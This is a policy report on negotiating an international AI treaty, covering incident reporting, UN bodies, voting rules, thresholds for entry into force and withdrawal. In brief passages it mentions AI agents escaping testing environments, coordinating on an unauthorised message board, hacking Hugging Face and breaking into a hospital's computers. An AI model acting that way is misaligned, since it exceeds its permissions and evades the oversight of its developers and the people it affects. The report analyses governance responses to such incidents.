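Starting with the United States and China makes sense for any treaty that limits development. In 1922 and 1963 the few states that had the weapons limited them first, although France and China stayed out of the test ban. Hatz cites research suggesting that the superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The American and Chinese governments don't yet seem to see AI that way. Hatz also cites a study of nuclear safety cooperation, which found that countries need a lot of trust to share complex safety technology because sharing it can expose secrets. Sharing ways to test AI models may be difficult for the same reason.

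Two rivals negotiating an agreement could also neglect everyone else's interests. They might settle on rules that protect their own companies' lead, or agree to warn each other about incidents without telling other countries.

Inviting every country from the start is closest to what China says it wants, and it would produce the most legitimate treaty. But the American government opposes global rules, and other countries disagree about how fast AI should develop. Oweke called persuading Washington to trust the UN "an extremely uphill task".

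The main reason to consider a treaty without the United States and China is that middle powers can begin without waiting for either. They would do best to choose a subject where cooperation among themselves is valuable and to make it easy for other states to join later. Talks between the United States and China could develop at the same time, and a shared definition of a serious incident might eventually link those talks to the treaty.

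### What works with partial membership

| Aim of the treaty | Useful without the United States and China? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | yes, in part | accidents inside American and Chinese labs |
| Common tests for models on sale | yes, if the market is large | models used only in-house |
| Reports from data-centre operators | for sites in member countries | most of the world's capacity |
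| Ban on using AI for biological weapons | in part | weapons developed elsewhere |
| Cap on development | no | nearly every frontier developer |

Incident reporting is the best candidate, because an AI incident often affects a country other than the one where the model was built. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers in Australia, the Australian government can tell other treaty members what happened whether or not the developer cooperates. Similarly, Swedish monitors detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had admitted the accident.

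The idea also has unusually broad support. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system, and Amodei and Altman made similar requests. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, told Stokel-Walker that international action might be achievable on detecting incidents and sharing information about them. Scholefield and colleagues see reporting as a way to build support for stricter rules, since people may act on AI risks only after seeing concrete harm.

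A reporting treaty without the United States and China would still miss the most worrying cases. Members would learn about an agent that had reached their networks, but not about one that tried to escape its developer's control and was stopped inside an American or Chinese lab. Members could narrow this gap by requiring companies that sell models in their countries to report serious incidents wherever they happen.

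A cap on development would bring no such partial benefit. If 40 middle powers stopped training large models, American and Chinese companies would carry on, and progress elsewhere would gradually undermine the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need 10²² in a little over four years, and their draft requires no approval below that level. They therefore want to restrict some AI research, which would require the agreement of the countries that do most of it.

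A cap adopted only by middle powers could even make the AI industry more concentrated. It would restrain companies such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, which are among the few serious developers outside the United States and China, and leave their customers to buy from American or Chinese competitors.

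## How could a separate AI conference work alongside the UN?

Willing governments could negotiate an AI treaty at their own conference and still use the UN's scientists, its political support and its treaty office. Neither of the UN's two bodies devoted to AI has authority to negotiate a treaty, so a conference would not take over their work.

### The Panel and the Dialogue

The UN General Assembly set out the mandates of both bodies in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted by consensus in August 2025.

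The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They publish one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs when they see a need. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the members can describe a danger but not recommend a ban.

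The consensus broke down when the Assembly appointed the members, whose term began in February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against.

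In June 2026 the Panel warned that AI could do "catastrophic harm", either by itself or through human misuse, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. In September it described how OpenAI's agents had broken out of their testing environments, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

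The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, where governments talk with companies, researchers and campaigners. Two co-chairs then write a summary. The Panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military AI, so they would be little help to a conference on autonomous weapons.

### What the first Dialogue produced

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports.

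The main product was an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs released on 8 September. They saw agreement emerging on four points, listed in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI could do a great deal for development, if governments weigh its benefits against its risks;
- gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit;
- governments must protect human rights, and children in particular;
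- no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

These points are not binding. Guterres also announced several initiatives at the meeting, including a child safety pledge and a global fund for AI, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026).

Delegations also agreed on less than the summary suggests. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three international lawyers, compared the delegations' statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules grounded in human rights law, but the joint statement of the Group of 77 (the main bloc of developing countries) and China did not mention human rights. The paper found very little in the statements on where states should deal with AI's risks to peace and security. It suggests that one theme, access to the technology, could produce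 real commitments.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder task than their predecessors because they must get governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a review of the UN's 2024 digital compact. The review falls in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, and the Assembly may then also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the Dialogue's openness gives it legitimacy but makes it harder for governments to agree on anything of substance.

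### Who wants a UN convention?

The clearest request came from Türkiye's President Erdoğan, who told the Assembly in September 2026 that a common legal framework for AI was "long overdue" and urged states to move faster towards a UN convention. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, more cautiously asked states to explore the idea of a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Singapore's proposed convention would leave the detailed rules to later agreements, as the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons does.

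On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to start discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", which he wanted them to develop within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would cover testing, transparency and independent evaluation, but he did not say it should be a treaty. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it.

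No majority for a UN convention is visible yet. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in September's general debate. But *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the positions of 11 governments from that week, and only Türkiye asked for a convention. Argentina's president opposed regulating in advance, and Nigeria's vice president refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance".

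Türkiye and Singapore also signed the Finnish-Norwegian call on frontier AI. They might well attend an outside conference, as long as it did not look like an attempt to replace the UN.

### What a conference could borrow

A conference could use the Panel's published findings without permission. This would give delegates a shared account of what AI agents have done, written by scientists from many regions, so they could spend their time on the rules. The Panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, has already asked for a common definition of an AI incident, which a reporting treaty would need first. But the treaty should not depend on the Panel for its daily operation, because the Panel may not continue after the coming review. Its findings are also unlikely to persuade the United States, which voted against appointing its members.

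The General Assembly could pass a resolution of support, as it did for a landmine ban in 1996, and no state could veto it. A resolution before the conference would reassure governments that dislike acting outside the UN, but opponents could try to amend it into a call to wait. Seeking the resolution after the treaty text is finished would be safer. The Assembly passed such a resolution for cluster munitions in December 2008, asking the Secretary-General to carry out the tasks that the new convention assigned to him.

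Those tasks included acting as depositary, a role the Secretary-General also has for the landmine treaty. An AI treaty would need a similar exception to the usual UN policy. States that distrust the host may prefer to send their ratifications to New York. A drawback is that the Secretary-General follows the General Assembly's view of who counts as a state. In 2007 the UN rejected Taiwan's attempt to join the convention on discrimination against women.

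If the treaty created a permanent organisation, it could later join the UN system as a specialised agency, through an agreement with the UN under Article 63 of the UN Charter. The aviation body ICAO did this in 1947. Specialised agencies keep their own members, budgets and voting rules, so joining would not give each UN member a veto over the treaty. The drafters would only need to give the organisation the power to make such an agreement.

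### Is an outside treaty legitimate?

Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead on AI because it is the only body where the whole world is represented. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the Assembly that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape".

A separate group's obligations to outside countries depend on how its rules affect them. If 30 governments agree to warn one another about AI incidents, countries outside the group lose nothing. But if the same 30 ban models that have not passed their tests, a developer in Viet Nam or Kenya has to follow rules that its own government may have had no part in writing in order to sell there. The group would then owe outside countries a chance to comment before it adopted the tests, and a fair way to join.

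An outside conference could easily leave out poorer countries, and a small one would add to the number of AI frameworks in which few countries take part. According to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, a 2024 UN report found that 118 countries belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives, while seven, all developed, belonged to every one. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the same paradox of many frameworks and few regular participants.

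Paying for travel, as Norway did for the cluster munitions talks, would solve part of the problem. Poorer governments also need a reason to come. Pakistan's foreign minister warned that slowing frontier AI "must not become a new form of gatekeeping", and a treaty that only imposed restrictions would look like gatekeeping. The Panel has found that AI models often work worse, and can be less safe, in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A treaty could therefore pair reporting duties with money for countries to test models in their own languages. The summit in Barbados also proposed shared regional pools of the chips used to run AI, and Mottley wants buyers to be able to cut off a model in an emergency.

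### Would it fragment the law?

Several treaties could give governments conflicting duties. For example, the outside treaty might require its parties to publish incident reports, and a later UN convention might require them to keep the same reports secret. Under the default rule in Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, two states that had joined both treaties would follow the later one where they conflict. A state in both and a state in only one would follow the treaty they share.

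Lawyers can work with this, but it would be a nuisance for others, since a company might have to publish a report for one government and withhold it from another. Drafters can avoid much of the problem by using the Panel's definitions, or any that the United States and China agree on for their alert channel. They could also specify that a later UN convention will prevail wherever its rules are at least as strict. Without that condition, states that wanted weaker rules could go to the UN to get them.

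The Dialogue could help here too, because its mandate includes making different countries' approaches compatible. EJIL: Talk! describes it as a place where states can compare the existing processes without replacing them. A core group could present its draft there each year and hear objections from countries outside the talks.

### Host, guests and Taiwan

The host needs money, experience and decent relations with governments that distrust one another. Norway, Canada and Ireland have the experience. A partner such as Singapore, Kenya or Barbados would make the process look less like a European project, and having two hosts would also protect it if one of them changed government. Switzerland will hold an AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and Japan wants to host one soon. Either could provide a venue and an audience, but may not want to risk its summit by attaching a treaty negotiation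 to it.

A conference on a reporting treaty could invite every state and ask those that want a vote to make a short declaration first. They would need to promise only to share information on serious incidents and to finish a binding text by a set date. The United States and China could observe, and join later without having to accept a cap on development.

Including Taiwan would be awkward. Taiwan makes most AI chips, so its participation matters a great deal for any treaty that tracks them, though little for incident reports. Inviting it as a state would keep China away, along with many governments that do not recognise Taiwan.

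A fishing treaty offers a way round this. In 2000, governments agreed a convention in Honolulu on tuna and similar fish in the western and central Pacific. It lets a "fishing entity" accept the rules and take part in decisions without becoming a party. Taiwan takes part on that basis under the name Chinese Taipei, and China is a member. New Zealand, not the UN, is the depositary. An AI treaty could create a similar category for a "chip-producing entity". China may be less willing to accept this for advanced chips than for tuna, in which case Taiwan could declare that it will follow the rules, as Scher and colleagues suggest.

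### Companies, voting and a deadline

Companies know more than most governments about how frontier models fail, so delegates would need them at the conference. The International Labour Organization offers a precedent for going beyond attendance, as it gives employers' and workers' representatives votes alongside governments. But that arrangement balances two opposed interests, and AI developers have no equally organised counterpart.

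It would be more sensible to let companies speak and submit evidence but not vote or attend the closed drafting sessions. Natorski finds that even in AI forums that include companies, states keep the decisive role in negotiating and carrying out commitments. The conference could also apply the Panel's conflict-of-interest rule to every outside expert, including academics with industry funding.

Companies' voluntary promises could supply some of a treaty's content. According to President Macron, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris declaration by 23 November. He wants to make accepting its principles a condition of market access, and a treaty could require governments to impose that condition.

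The Dublin rules for the cluster munitions treaty, which allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort, are a good model for voting. An AI conference could add a safeguard from the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which requires certain decisions to pass by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. This stops either group from outvoting the other, but makes decisions harder to pass.

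A deadline of about 14 months would fit the UN calendar and resemble the pace of the landmine and cluster munitions talks. One possible timetable is:

| Date | Already on the calendar | What the conference's sponsors could do |
|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | second Global Dialogue, New York | circulate an entry declaration |
| June 2027 | Swiss AI summit, Geneva | hold a first preparatory meeting |
| November 2027 | end of the year Guterres gave governments | circulate a full draft |
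| Early 2028 | Assembly session that reviews the digital compact | present the draft to UN members |
| July 2028 | nothing yet | adopt the treaty at a diplomatic conference |

The sponsors should not make any of these steps wait for a UN decision, because a government that delayed the decision would then delay the conference too.

### Rules that can change

AI changes faster than most treaties. The usual way to amend a treaty is slow. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so two versions of one treaty can be in force at the same time. *Watch live day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (Chan, 2025) reported a proposal for a framework convention that diplomats could update as the technology advances.

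Two older treaties show how a treaty's rules can be updated. Under the Chicago Convention, ICAO's council adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of member states object. A state that cannot comply with a standard can notify the others of how its own rules differ. The Montreal Protocol is stricter, because its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered and the new limits bind every party without fresh ratification.

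An AI treaty could put its lasting duties in the main text and its definitions, reporting forms and technical thresholds in annexes. ICAO's method suits the annexes better than the main text, because many parliaments would hesitate to accept duties that other countries could add to by vote.

The parties would also need a way to raise a cap on computing if AI became safer. Finke considers giving the decision to a council of experts, but notes that governments might weigh the risks differently from the council, for example by worrying more about unemployment than about rogue AI. The council could instead answer narrower technical questions that the parties had chosen in advance. Finke recommends setting limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them.

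### When should the treaty take effect?

Negotiators can have a treaty take effect once a set number of states ratify it, once the ratifying states account for a set share of some relevant quantity, or once certain named states ratify it. The choice determines who can block it.

If a treaty takes effect once a set number of states ratify it, regardless of which ones, no single state can block it. The High Seas Treaty needed 60 ratifications, reached them in September 2025 and was due to take effect the following January, according to Asia News Network's *Weakening of UN would be dire for small states like Singapore*. The weakness of this rule for an AI treaty is that 60 states with hardly any computing power could bring the treaty into force.

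A threshold based on share of computing power would prevent that. Suppose country A has 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, country B has 15 per cent, and all other countries together have 25 per cent. (The real distribution is also very uneven.) The others can reach at most 40 per cent without A, but 85 per cent without B. A country can block the treaty if the threshold is higher than everyone else's combined share.

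| Share needed | Can it start without A? | Can it start without B? | Can it start without either? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | yes | yes | yes |
| 35% | yes | yes | no |
| 55% | no | yes | no |
| 85% | no | yes, if all the others ratify | no |
| 86% | no | no | no |

At a threshold of 55 per cent, A can block the treaty but B cannot. B can block it only if the threshold is above 85 per cent, and A can then block it too.

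A could also satisfy the 55 per cent rule alone, so the treaty should require a minimum number of states as well. The Paris Agreement on climate change did this by requiring 55 parties that together produced 55 per cent of emissions.

In the 35 per cent row, neither A nor B can block the treaty alone, but if A refuses to join, B gains a veto. This happened with the Kyoto Protocol, which could not take effect until developed countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States accounted for 36.1 per cent and Russia for 17.4 per cent. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the remaining countries could reach 63.9 per cent with Russia but only 46.5 per cent without it. Russia did not ratify until late 2004, and gained a good deal of bargaining power in the meantime.

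Countries' shares of computing power would be harder to use than their shares of emissions, because they change every few months and companies keep some of the data private. The treaty would have to use figures from a single date, as the Kyoto Protocol did, and specify whether a data centre counts towards the share of the country where it stands or of its owner's country.

Naming the states that must ratify a treaty avoids the need for measurement. The 1996 test-ban treaty lists 44, chosen because they took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. Each has a veto over the treaty's entry into force, whatever its size. India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed, the United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty is still not in force after 30 years, although its monitoring network already operates. For AI, a list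 containing only A and B would create the same two vetoes as an 86 per cent threshold and be much easier to apply, but it would not cover any other country that later became a leading developer.

A fallback rule for when a treaty takes effect can limit the power of a veto. The Pacific tuna convention required ratifications from certain groups of countries, but if these did not come within three years, 13 ratifications from any of the negotiating states would be enough. The convention took effect under this fallback in 2004.

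These methods suit different duties, and one treaty could combine them. Incident reporting could begin after 20 ratifications, because it helps even a small group of states. A cap on development could take effect only once both A and B had joined, since it would achieve little without them.

### Leaving the treaty

If the treaty had no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention would allow a state to leave only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implied it, and the state would have to give a year's notice. Governments unsure how AI will develop would probably refuse to join on those terms.

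The right notice period for withdrawal depends on what the treaty restricts. For a cap on computing, Finke recommends four months. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members could respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. A little over a quarter of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less. For incident reporting, a year would be better, because sharing reports for a few more months would not put a party behind a rival.

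Some treaties also require a state to explain why it is leaving. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a description of the "extraordinary events" behind a withdrawal, but this did not prevent a long dispute over whether North Korea had left legally. A simpler option is a fixed term, like the 25 years that the same treaty ran before its parties agreed in 1995, without a vote, to extend it indefinitely. If a treaty capping AI had a fixed term, however, companies could spend its last years stockpiling chips in case the parties let it lapse.

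Withdrawals can also upset the bargain on entry into force. Under Article 55, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed for it to enter into force. If A left after a cap had taken effect, B would still have to obey the cap while A, its main rival, would not. The drafters could prevent this with a clause that automatically suspends the cap if A or B leaves. The reporting duties could continue without either of them. A state that leaves should still have to protect the confidential reports it has already received.
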